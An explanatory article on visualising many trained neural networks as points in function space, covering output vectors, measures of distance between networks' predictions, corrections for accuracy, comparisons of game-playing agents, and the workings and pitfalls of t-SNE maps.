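# Visualising collections of trained networks in function space with t-SNE

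## Describing a trained network by its outputs

A map of networks in function space is a two-dimensional picture in which each point represents one trained neural network. Two points should lie close together when their networks give similar outputs on the same inputs. Researchers use these maps to compare many networks, such as copies of one design that started from different random numbers, a single network at successive moments of its training, or language models from different developers. They often draw the maps with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), an algorithm that places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near.

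### Networks, weights and training runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through successive layers of simple units, which transform it into an output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

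A network that sorts images into C classes ends in C raw scores, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A training run starts from random weights. The training algorithm runs the network on labelled examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A random seed usually fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same design with different seeds end in different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during the run, and the sequence of checkpoints from one run is its trajectory. Each checkpoint is a complete network that gives an output for any input, so it can have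 its own point on a map. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, saved each about 70 times, and had 151,407 networks to compare after dropping some failed runs.

### Why the weights are a poor basis for comparison

A network's weights determine everything it does, but many different lists of weights give exactly the same function. Measuring the distance between weights can therefore separate networks that behave identically.

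Two hidden units are enough to see it. Take a network with one input x, one output, and ReLU (written σ) as its activation function:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂)

Suppose the first unit has w = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, and the second has w = −1, b = 1 and a = 3. Then f(x) = 2σ(x) + 3σ(1 − x), which is 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, only reorders the sum, so the output is the same for every x. However, the weight list changes from (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2), and the straight-line distance between the two lists is √12, or about 3.5. Averaging the lists gives a network that computes a different function. Both of its units have w = 0, b = 0.5 and a = 2.5, so its output is 2.5 for every x.

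A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the counts for several hidden layers are multiplied together. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a plain network of three layers with 512 units each. The upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². The random seed alone determines which of these equivalent orders a training run reaches.

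Reordering works with any activation function. With ReLU, the weights can also be rescaled, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In the example, the first unit could have w = 10 and a = 0.2 instead of w = 1 and a = 2, and f would stay the same. The factor can be any positive number, so infinitely many lists give the same f. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails for general activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists a more limited change that works for tanh, which is to flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The length of the list can also vary, because replacing one hidden unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, gives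 a wider network that computes the same function.

One could undo the reordering before comparing the weights. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote three algorithms that reorder the units of one network to match another's, so that they could merge the two networks by averaging their weights. They proved that finding the best match from the weights alone is computationally intractable in general for networks of more than two layers, but their approximation usually took between seconds and a few minutes. This only partly solves the problem of mapping many networks. Matching units one to one requires networks with the same architecture (the arrangement and sizes of the layers), and rescaling and other equivalences remain after the units are in order. Even when the weights are well aligned, the distance between them doesn't measure how much the outputs differ, because a small change to one weight may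 alter thousands of outputs while a large change to another may alter none.

### The output vector

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, wanted to follow a hundred training runs at once. They argued that weights could not be compared directly because parameters can be reordered, and proposed comparing functions instead. They defined a function as the infinite ordered set of its output values on all possible inputs. Nobody can compute that set, but the outputs on a finite number of inputs, "preferably plausible ones", approximate it. So they ran each network on the images of a test set and joined all its outputs into one long vector, which gave the network's position in "function space".

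Function space is thus the space in which a network's place depends on the input-to-output function it computes and not on its weights. The fixed, finite list of inputs on which every network in the collection runs is the probe set, and all of one network's outputs on the probe set, joined into one list of numbers, are its output vector. In symbols, if the probe set is x₁, …, x_N and f(xₙ) is the list of C probabilities that network f gives for input xₙ, the output vector is

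v(f) = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_N))

and it has N × C entries. Erhan and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images and ten classes, which makes 100,000 numbers per network. Strictly speaking, one number in every ten is redundant, because the ten probabilities for an image add up to one. Mao and colleagues count the dimensions that way, as N × (C − 1), and get 450,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

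The length of the output vector does not depend on the size of the network. The networks Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had between 0.3 million and 43.9 million weights, but the output vector of the smallest can still be subtracted from that of the largest, entry by entry. This works because each column of a classifier's output table refers to the same class in every network, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Hidden units do not correspond in this way, so the seventh hidden unit of one network has no fixed counterpart in another.

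A network's output can be recorded as logits, as probabilities or as only the most probable class for each input. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Two networks that differ only by such a constant can therefore be far apart when compared by their logits, even though their probabilities are identical. Recording only the most probable class discards the network's confidence, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the digit 7 both become "7".

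Using a finite probe set also limits the comparison. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, of which the MNIST test set holds 10,000. Most of the others are visual noise, on which a digit classifier's behaviour doesn't matter, and this is a good reason to prefer plausible inputs. But many are not noise, such as digits in an unfamiliar hand or on a dark background. Two networks with different output vectors must compute different functions, but networks with equal vectors may still differ on inputs outside the probe set. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only reflect inputs that are easy to classify, and that out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, tend to amplify the differences.

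### From output vectors to a map

Getting from a collection of trained networks to a picture takes five steps.

1. Choose a probe set and run every network on it.
2. Join each network's outputs into its output vector.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of output vectors.
4. Project: find a position in the plane for each network so that the distances on paper reflect the measured ones as well as they can.
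5. Colour the points by something known about the networks, such as their architecture or how long they had trained.

The analyst makes a choice at every step and also decides which networks go into the collection. Erhan and colleagues used test images, projected the vectors once with t-SNE at its default settings and once with Isomap, which gives more weight to the overall layout, and coloured the points by training iteration. For their main picture, Mao and colleagues used training images, measured distance by how much two networks' predicted probabilities overlap, and coloured the points by architecture. They used a projection that preserves long distances instead of t-SNE, which they said approximately preserves local distances but distorts the global arrangement.

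The choice between training and test images can greatly affect how different two networks appear. In the CIFAR-10 results that Mao and colleagues report, fully connected networks (in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer) had a median error of 1.5% on the training images, and large residual networks (a deeper design with shortcuts between layers) had 0.0%. Two trained networks with these error rates assign different classes to about 1.5% of the training images. On the test images the median errors were 39.7% and 9.6%, so two networks with those rates must disagree on at least 30% of the images. The same pair could therefore be close neighbours on a map made from training images and far apart on one made from test images.

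Colour is the only choice that does not affect the points' positions. The projection does not use the labels, so when points of the same colour cluster, the grouping comes from the outputs and the earlier choices.

### Maps of networks and maps of inputs

Readers who know t-SNE from machine learning have probably seen a different kind of plot, in which each point is an input. To make one, a researcher runs a single network on, say, 10,000 images, records the activations (the units' values) in a hidden layer, and uses t-SNE to plot one point per image, usually coloured by class. If the images are of digits, separate clusters of 3s and 8s suggest that the hidden layer distinguishes the two.

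In a map of networks, each point is one network, described by its outputs on the 10,000 images, so a hundred networks give a hundred points. A cluster means that several networks respond alike across the probe set. It doesn't show whether any of them can tell a 3 from an 8, because networks that make the same mistakes cluster as readily as networks that make none. A map of images may use the same algorithm and look the same, so the first thing to check is what each point represents.

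### Outputs, representations and mechanisms

A map built from output vectors is direct evidence only about what the networks output. A reader might also take a cluster of networks as evidence about how they represent their inputs or how they compute, but any such evidence is indirect.

The representation of an input is the pattern of activations that it produces in a network's hidden layers. It can change while the function stays fixed. In the original network with two hidden units, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 produce the hidden activations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0), so input 1 lies nearer to input 2 (distance 1) than to input 0 (distance 1.41). Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves every output unchanged, but the activations become (0, 1), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and input 1 is then almost equally far from the other two. Theiss, Saxe and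 colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove for networks with one hidden layer that such changes can considerably reshape the layout of the representations, and that the scope for reshaping grows as the network gains units beyond those its function needs.

A network's mechanism is the internal computation that turns its input into its output. It is harder to specify than an output vector, and it also differs from the representation, since few people would say that the rescaled network works in a new way, although its activations differ. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every input. For example, a sorting program that inserts items into place one at a time returns the same lists as one that splits the list and merges the sorted halves, so no probe set could distinguish them by their outputs.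 Other mechanisms produce the same outputs on a particular probe set only because of the inputs it contains. If every 7 in the probe set has a crossbar, a network that relies on the crossbar and one that relies on the whole shape may have identical output vectors, but a 7 without a crossbar would separate them.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Distance between output vectors is therefore evidence that the networks differ internally, but networks with similar outputs may still work in different ways.

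## Measuring the distance between two networks

Several formulas can turn two output vectors into a single distance, and they don't always agree on which networks are close together. A small example makes the differences easy to follow. Suppose that three networks sort four inputs into two classes and give class 1 these probabilities:

| Network | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
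| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The remaining probability goes to class 2. A and B both predict class 1 for the first two inputs and class 2 for the others, but B does so with much lower confidence. C's outputs match A's exactly on three inputs, but C predicts the other class on the fourth.

### Labels or probabilities

The simplest measure is the share of inputs that two networks label differently, where a network's label is its most probable class. Klabunde and colleagues call this disagreement and note that others call it churn or jitter. Disagreement is 0 between A and B and 1 in 4 between A and C, so A's nearest neighbour is B.

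Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, uses the probabilities instead. One subtracts one output vector from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. A and B differ by 0.3 on all four inputs, which gives √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6. A and C differ by 0.5 on one input, which gives 0.5. A's nearest neighbour is now C. (These figures use only the class 1 probabilities. Including class 2 multiplies both by √2 and leaves the order the same.)

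The more useful answer depends on what the networks are for. A program that acts only on the top class would behave identically with A or B on these inputs, but a hospital that refers uncertain scans to a doctor would get very different results, because B is uncertain about everything.

Because Euclidean distance squares the differences, a difference of 0.5 on one input counts as much as differences of 0.1 on 25 inputs. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a version that computes the distance on each input and averages the results, so the 25 small differences together count five times as much as the large one.

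All these measures compare two networks at a time, so the distances between pairs can be small even when the group as a whole disagrees on many more inputs. If ten networks each mislabel a different 1% of the inputs and get the rest right, every pair disagrees on 2% of the inputs, but the ten networks don't all agree with each other on 10%. Klabunde and colleagues call this last figure ambiguity. There may therefore be many inputs on which the networks in a tight cluster on a map don't all agree.

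### Changes in confidence

B is A with its logits divided by about 5.4. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, which equals ln(p / (1 − p)) when class 1 has probability p. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.20, and 0.6 to a difference of 0.41. Dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so the labels stay the same. Changing only a network's confidence can therefore move it a long way in function space.

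Training can cause this kind of movement. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) observed in *Deep Ensembles* that the weights of their image classifiers kept growing during training. They attributed this to the usual training objective, which continues to improve as the network puts more probability on the correct class, even when that class is already the top choice. Larger weights tend to produce larger logits, so a trajectory may keep moving after the predicted labels have stopped changing.

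Comparing logits instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Measured by logit differences, A is 3.58 from B and 2.60 from C. Logits also stretch the scale near certainty. Moving from a probability of 0.99 to 0.999 changes the logit difference by 2.31, slightly more than moving from 0.5 to 0.9. The analyst must also remove any constant shared by all of an input's logits, which the softmax ignores, for instance by subtracting their average.

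An overall change in confidence does not affect the angle between two logit vectors. The angle is 0° for A and B and about 36° for A and C. However, if a network becomes more confident on some inputs than on others, the angle changes even if every label stays the same.

Another option, surrogate churn, has a setting α that controls how much confidence matters. For each input, it divides each network's probabilities by that network's largest and raises the results to the power α. It then halves the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks and averages over the inputs. With α = 1, the default given by Klabunde and colleagues, A is closer to C (0.15) than to B (0.28). With α = 3, A is closer to B (0.15) than to C (0.21). As α increases further, the measure approaches plain disagreement.

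### KL divergence and its symmetric relatives

Euclidean distance treats probabilities like any other numbers. Other measures use the fact that each network gives a probability distribution for every input. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁ / q₁) + … + p_C ln(p_C / q_C)

The KL divergence between two output distributions p and q is zero when they are identical. It is asymmetric. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), KL(p‖q) is 0.23 but KL(q‖p) is 0.31. A t-SNE map uses one distance for each pair of networks, so the analyst has to combine the two directions or use a symmetric measure. KL divergence also has no upper limit. If, on one input, a class is likely under p but has almost no probability under q, that input can dominate the average over the probe set.

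The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2 is the average of the two distributions. It is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Klabunde and colleagues describe it as a common choice for assessing similarity, whereas KL divergence is common in distillation, which trains one network to imitate another.

The Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances both start from the overlap between the distributions:

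BC(p, q) = √(p₁q₁) + … + √(p_C q_C)

The overlap, BC, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no class in common. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − BC), which can't exceed 1. It equals the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2, so it is easy to compute with ordinary software. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln BC, which has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues used this distance, averaged over images, for their maps of training runs.

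The table gives the results for the three networks. The divergences and the Bhattacharyya distance are averages over the four inputs, and the Hellinger figure is the square root of the average squared distance.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with different labels | 0 | 0.25 | B |
| Euclidean, class 1 probabilities | 0.60 | 0.50 | C |
| Euclidean, logit differences | 3.58 | 2.60 | C |
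| KL divergence, with A as p | 0.226 | 0.138 | C |
| KL divergence, with A as q | 0.311 | 0.188 | C |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.063 | 0.037 | C |
| Hellinger | 0.255 | 0.197 | C |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.067 | 0.042 | C |

Here, the choice between labels and probabilities matters more than the choice among probability-based measures. Those measures can still disagree, mostly when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose one pair of networks gives a class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9, and another pair gives it 0.6 and 0.4. Euclidean distance puts the first pair closer together. KL divergence puts the second pair closer (0.081 against 0.100), even though only the second pair disagrees about the label, and its symmetric variants rank the pairs the same way. On a set of easy images, where most probabilities are near 1, KL divergence and its variants can therefore turn small differences in confidence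 into large distances.

The choice of distance may not affect the conclusion. Fort and colleagues compared variants of one trained network with separately trained networks. They mainly used disagreement, but reported that KL divergence and other distances between the output distributions led to equivalent conclusions. Repeating a map with a second distance takes little compute and can show whether the same holds for another collection.

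### Why accurate networks look alike

Two accurate networks must agree on most inputs, simply because both usually give the correct answer. Fort and colleagues worked out how much two networks would disagree if their errors were independent and they spread their wrong answers evenly over the other classes. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and C classes, the expected disagreement is

d = a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(C − 2) / (C − 1)

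The first two terms cover inputs that only one network classifies correctly, so the two labels must differ. The last term covers inputs that both networks misclassify. The labels then differ unless both networks predict the same wrong class, which has probability 1/(C − 1).

Two networks that share nothing except their accuracy disagree less often the more accurate they are. With ten classes, they disagree on 18.9% of the inputs if both are 90% accurate and on 57.6% if both are 64% accurate, so the accurate pair would be three times as close. Those were roughly the accuracies of the best and worst of the three designs that Fort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the same point by noting that two independent models agree by chance on at least 81% of questions if both are 90% accurate, but on at least 25% if both are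 50% accurate.

Measures based on probabilities have the same problem. A perfect and fully confident network has an output vector with a 1 for every correct class and a 0 everywhere else. Any two networks whose outputs are close to that vector must be close to each other, since the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from it.

Distances between networks should reflect accuracy, because accuracy is part of what a network does and a map in function space ought to separate good networks from bad ones. But two networks may be close only because both have learned the task, so closeness alone is not evidence that they have learned the same peculiarities. Colouring the points by accuracy is a simple check. If the colours change smoothly across the map, accuracy may explain much of the layout.

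### Correcting for accuracy

Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the error rate. Networks that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree, and the division removes most of this effect. The correction isn't exact. The disagreements of the two independent pairs above, 0.189 and 0.576, become 1.89 and 1.60, so the more accurate pair now looks slightly further apart.

Fort and colleagues therefore also calculated upper and lower limits on disagreement for comparison. The upper limit assumes independent errors, as above. The lower limit assumes that a network's predicted labels match a reference network's except for random changes. If the reference is 90% accurate and the changes reduce accuracy to 80%, the two disagree on about 11% of the inputs in a ten-class task. An independent network with 80% accuracy would disagree with the reference on about 28%. Even separately trained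 networks disagreed less than the upper limit in the experiments, so their errors were not fully independent. One likely reason is that some images are difficult for all of them.

The correction is also asymmetric when the accuracies differ, because the analyst must choose whose error rate to divide by. Klabunde and colleagues describe a symmetric alternative that rescales the disagreement between the smallest and largest values the error rates allow. The smallest is the difference between the two error rates, and the largest is their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater). A score of 0 means that the networks disagree as little as their error rates allow, so two networks with very different accuracies can score 0 and still disagree on many inputs.

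Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took a different approach, which they called error consistency. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, and counted two networks as agreeing on an input if both were right or both were wrong. If o is the observed share of such inputs, the share expected from independent errors is

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is

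κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, applied to right and wrong answers. It is 0 when the networks agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same inputs. If two networks are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and share 60 of those errors, both are right on 860 images and both wrong on 60, so o = 0.92. Since e = 0.82, κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when the accuracies are equal, as they are here, κ can be read as the fraction of results copied from one network to the other. The agreement in this example is the same as if one network had copied 56% of its right-or-wrong results from the other and produced the rest independently.

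The next table shows these measures for three pairs of networks with independent errors in a ten-class task. An ideal correction for accuracy would give the same value in every column.

| Measure | 90% and 90% | 64% and 64% | 90% and 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Disagreement divided by error rate | 1.89 | 1.60 | 4.20 or 1.17 |
| Disagreement between its limits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
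| Cohen's kappa on the labels | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes that the networks use all ten labels equally often. Applying Cohen's kappa to the labels themselves corrects for the agreement expected from how often each network uses each label, but most of the effect of accuracy remains. Only error consistency removes the agreement expected from the two networks' accuracies alone.

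However, it ignores which wrong answer each network gives. When Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers, the highest value was 0.79, between two networks of different designs, with 121 and 18 layers. The comparison used line drawings, which these networks classified correctly only 24% and 20% of the time. Most of their agreement therefore came from drawings that both got wrong, and they may have given different wrong answers to many of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes CAPA, a variant for language models that corrects for accuracy and also accounts for which wrong answers the models give.

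Error consistency still depends on accuracy in other ways. A network that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 64% of the time can't have a κ above 0.33, even if the worse network misclassifies every image that the better one does. If exactly one network is perfect, κ is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. In the example with networks A, B and C, if A's labels are correct, κ is undefined for A and B, and 0 for A and C. This makes the measure unsuitable for training images that many of the networks classify perfectly, and dividing by the error rate fails there for the same reason.

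The estimates are also noisy, since they depend on a small number of errors. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs. They recommend estimating this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which recalculates κ on many new sets of inputs drawn at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed. When they reanalysed earlier results with the bootstrap, the gap between humans and image classifiers remained, but many of the reported differences between classifiers were not statistically significant. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses κ as one of three measures of how closely the errors of two classifiers match.

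An analyst can base a map on error consistency by using 1 − κ as the distance. The map would then show which networks make errors on the same inputs. It would no longer show which networks are accurate, so it is best drawn alongside an uncorrected map.

### Agents that choose their own inputs

These methods assume that every network receives the same inputs. This may not hold for agents, which observe a situation, choose an action and then observe the result. Two agents that start a video game in the same position may soon see different screens because they made different moves. There are two main ways to compare agents.

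One way to compare game-playing agents is to record a set of game states, show them all to every agent, and compare the probabilities that the agents give to each action. The recorded states serve as the probe set, and all the distances above apply. The results depend on whose play supplied the states. If they all come from one agent, the others may have to respond to situations that they would never reach and never learned to handle. Taking equal numbers of states from every agent reduces this bias. Some agents don't output probabilities. An agent trained with a value-based method estimates the future score for each action, so it is safest to compare it with other agents by the action each would choose.

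The other way is to let the agents play and compare the states they visit. This can give a very different result. Two agents may choose the same action in 99% of recorded states but turn in opposite directions at the first junction, and then see almost none of the same places. Other agents may often press different buttons when the buttons do nothing, and visit exactly the same states.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) used the second method in *An Atari Model Zoo*. They gathered agents trained with seven algorithms across 55 Atari games, let each play for 2,500 steps, and saved the screens and the game's memory. They used t-SNE to place memory states from several agents on one map. They chose memory states because each network learns its own hidden representation, whereas the 1,024 bits of memory mean the same thing whichever agent is playing.

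Each point on these maps is one frame of a game, so an agent appears as a cloud of points. On the map for Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent trained with A2C, which adjusts an agent's choices directly by gradient, overlapped with the agent trained with ES, an evolutionary method. The agent trained with Ape-X, a value-based method, occupied a separate region. Videos of the games showed that the A2C and ES agents had learned the same mediocre strategy. The map used only one playthrough per agent, but a classifier that Such and colleagues trained to identify the algorithm from a single screen supported the result. For Seaquest, it most often confused A2C, ES and a second evolutionary method with one another.

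The overlap is evidence that the agents reach similar situations, but not direct evidence that they would choose the same action in them. A reader also cannot measure the distance between two agents on such a map, because neither agent has a single position. To give each agent one point, an analyst could divide the possible states into groups and record the share of time each agent spends in each group. Each agent's shares add up to one, so the analyst can compare two agents' shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, as with a classifier's probabilities.

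## How t-SNE turns distances into a map

The distances between three networks form a triangle, which can be drawn on paper without error. Fifty networks may need 49 dimensions, and usually no arrangement in the plane reproduces all 1,225 distances between them. Every projection method therefore distorts some distances to preserve others. Van der Maaten and Hinton designed t-SNE (*Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, 2008) to keep near neighbours together and let long distances vary.

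t-SNE first converts the measured distances between networks into probabilities, one for each pair. It then computes similar probabilities from the distances between points on the map, and moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

The first step centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on each network. If d(i, j) is the distance between networks i and j, the neighbour probability of j for i is

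p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every network k except i. The probabilities for each i add up to one. They fall quickly with distance, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σᵢ, which is the width of the bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton used Euclidean distance, but an analyst can substitute another measure, such as the Hellinger distance.

The squared Euclidean distances from A are 0.36 to B and 0.25 to C. If the denominator 2σ² is 0.1, the two exponentials are exp(−3.6) = 0.027 and exp(−2.5) = 0.082. Dividing each by their sum gives B a probability of about 0.25 and C about 0.75. C is 17% closer to A than B is, but its probability is three times as high.

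The user doesn't set the bandwidths directly. Instead, the user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the algorithm finds the bandwidth that gives each network this perplexity. The definition is

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the neighbour probabilities in bits. The perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with substantial probability, and it is exactly five when five neighbours have equal probabilities and the rest have zero. For A, H is 0.81 and the perplexity is about 1.75. Halving 2σ² to 0.05 lowers the perplexity to 1.38, and doubling it to 0.2 raises it to 1.93. Because a wider Gaussian always gives a higher perplexity, a binary search can find the bandwidth that gives the chosen perplexity. For a perplexity of 1.75, 2σ² must be about 0.045 for B and 0.055 for C. In larger collections, networks in crowded regions get narrower Gaussians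 than isolated networks.

Adding the same constant c to every squared distance leaves all these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. If the squared distances from A to B and C were 10.36 and 10.25, B and C would still have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, although they would be almost equally far from A.

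Neighbour probabilities are not symmetric. B's nearest neighbour is C, but C's nearest neighbour is A, so p(C|B) is 0.75 and p(B|C) is 0.25. The algorithm averages the two directions and divides by the number of networks, n:

p(i, j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

This gives 0.25 for A and C, 0.167 for B and C, and 0.083 for A and B. The values add up to one when each pair is counted in both directions. The formula also ensures that each network's joint probabilities total at least 1/(2n), however remote the network is. Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because an outlier's position would otherwise barely affect the result.

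### Placing the points in the plane

For the map, the algorithm uses a different curve. If m(i, j) is the distance between two points on the map, their joint probability is

q(i, j) = (1 + m(i, j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + m(k, l)²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. The curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, hence the "t" in t-SNE. It has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. In the older method, SNE, which used exp(−m²) on the map, similarity falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 2.1. With the t-distribution, it takes a distance of 9.9.

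The heavier tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024 but the area of a circle by only 4, so a network may have far more moderately distant neighbours than the plane has room for at that distance. In SNE, each of these neighbours pulled only weakly, but together they drew the points into the centre and closed the gaps between clusters. The t-distribution allows moderate distances to become long ones on the map, which removes most of this pull.

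The algorithm then looks for the positions that minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

cost = Σ p(i, j) ln(p(i, j) / q(i, j))

Two networks that are similar in function space (high p) but far apart on the map (low q) add a lot to the loss. If p is near zero, the pair adds almost nothing, however high its q is. The only penalty is indirect: the q values sum to one, so a high q for this pair leaves less for the true neighbours. t-SNE therefore penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing dissimilar networks side by side.

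For three networks, t-SNE's loss can fall to zero. The original distances were 0.50 between A and C, 0.56 between B and C, and 0.60 between A and B. Map distances of 1.53, 2 and 3, in the same order, match the probabilities exactly, and so do distances of 5.69, 7 and 9.95. Both maps keep the distances in the right order, but their overall size is arbitrary. They also change the proportions. The longest distance was originally 1.2 times the shortest, but it is 1.96 times the shortest on the first map and 1.75 times on the second.

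For larger collections, the algorithm starts from random positions close to the origin and improves them by gradient descent. The gradient for point i, at position yᵢ, is

4 Σ (p(i, j) − q(i, j)) (yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + m(i, j)²)

where the sum runs over all other points j. Each step moves the points against the gradient. (The pseudocode in the paper adds the gradient, but a program has to subtract it to lower the cost.) Two points attract each other if p is greater than q, because they are then too far apart on the map, and repel each other if q is greater than p. When A, B and C start almost on top of one another, every q is 0.167. A and C attract each other, A and B repel each other, and B and C at first do neither.

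Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied all the p values by 4 during the first 50, a technique they call early exaggeration. During those 50 steps, attraction dominates, and natural clusters contract into tight clumps. The empty space around the clumps makes it easier for them to move past one another into a better overall arrangement.

### What a reader can infer from a map

A t-SNE map is best at showing which networks are near neighbours, because t-SNE's heaviest penalty is for placing near neighbours far apart. Most other features of the map are much less reliable.

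The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, because the cost depends only on distances between points and so stays the same when the map is rotated or reflected. *Visualizing Representations* (2015), an essay on looking inside neural networks, advises against labelling the axes and calls closeness the only really meaningful thing on a t-SNE plot.

The size and density of a cluster on the map are unreliable because t-SNE gives each network its own bandwidth. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, generated two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. If one architecture gives nearly the same network from every seed and another gives very different ones, the two groups may look equally compact on the map. To compare how much they vary, a reader has to use the original distances.

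Gaps between clusters often mean little, because the Gaussian makes all long distances look alike. With 2σ² at 0.1, squared distances of 4 and 9 give exp(−40) and exp(−90), which are both effectively zero, so t-SNE barely distinguishes between them. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. The map showed this well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

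### Perplexity and starting positions in small collections

Van der Maaten and Hinton used a perplexity of 40 for their published maps, which show between 400 and 6,000 points. A perplexity of 40 is less than 1% of the largest collection and 10% of the smallest. A researcher with only 50 trained networks can't copy this setting, because it would cover 82% of each network's possible neighbours. At the maximum of 49, all neighbours have equal probabilities regardless of distance, so the map contains no information about the networks. The common software defaults of 30 and 50 are therefore too high for 50 networks.

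A perplexity of 5 would restore the 10% share, but low values can produce clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. At a perplexity of 30, the map spread the points fairly evenly, but at 2 it seemed to show dramatic clusters, because with so few neighbours, small accidental differences in distance decide the layout. The useful range of perplexity for tens of networks is narrow, and it may not exist if the groups are very unequal in size.

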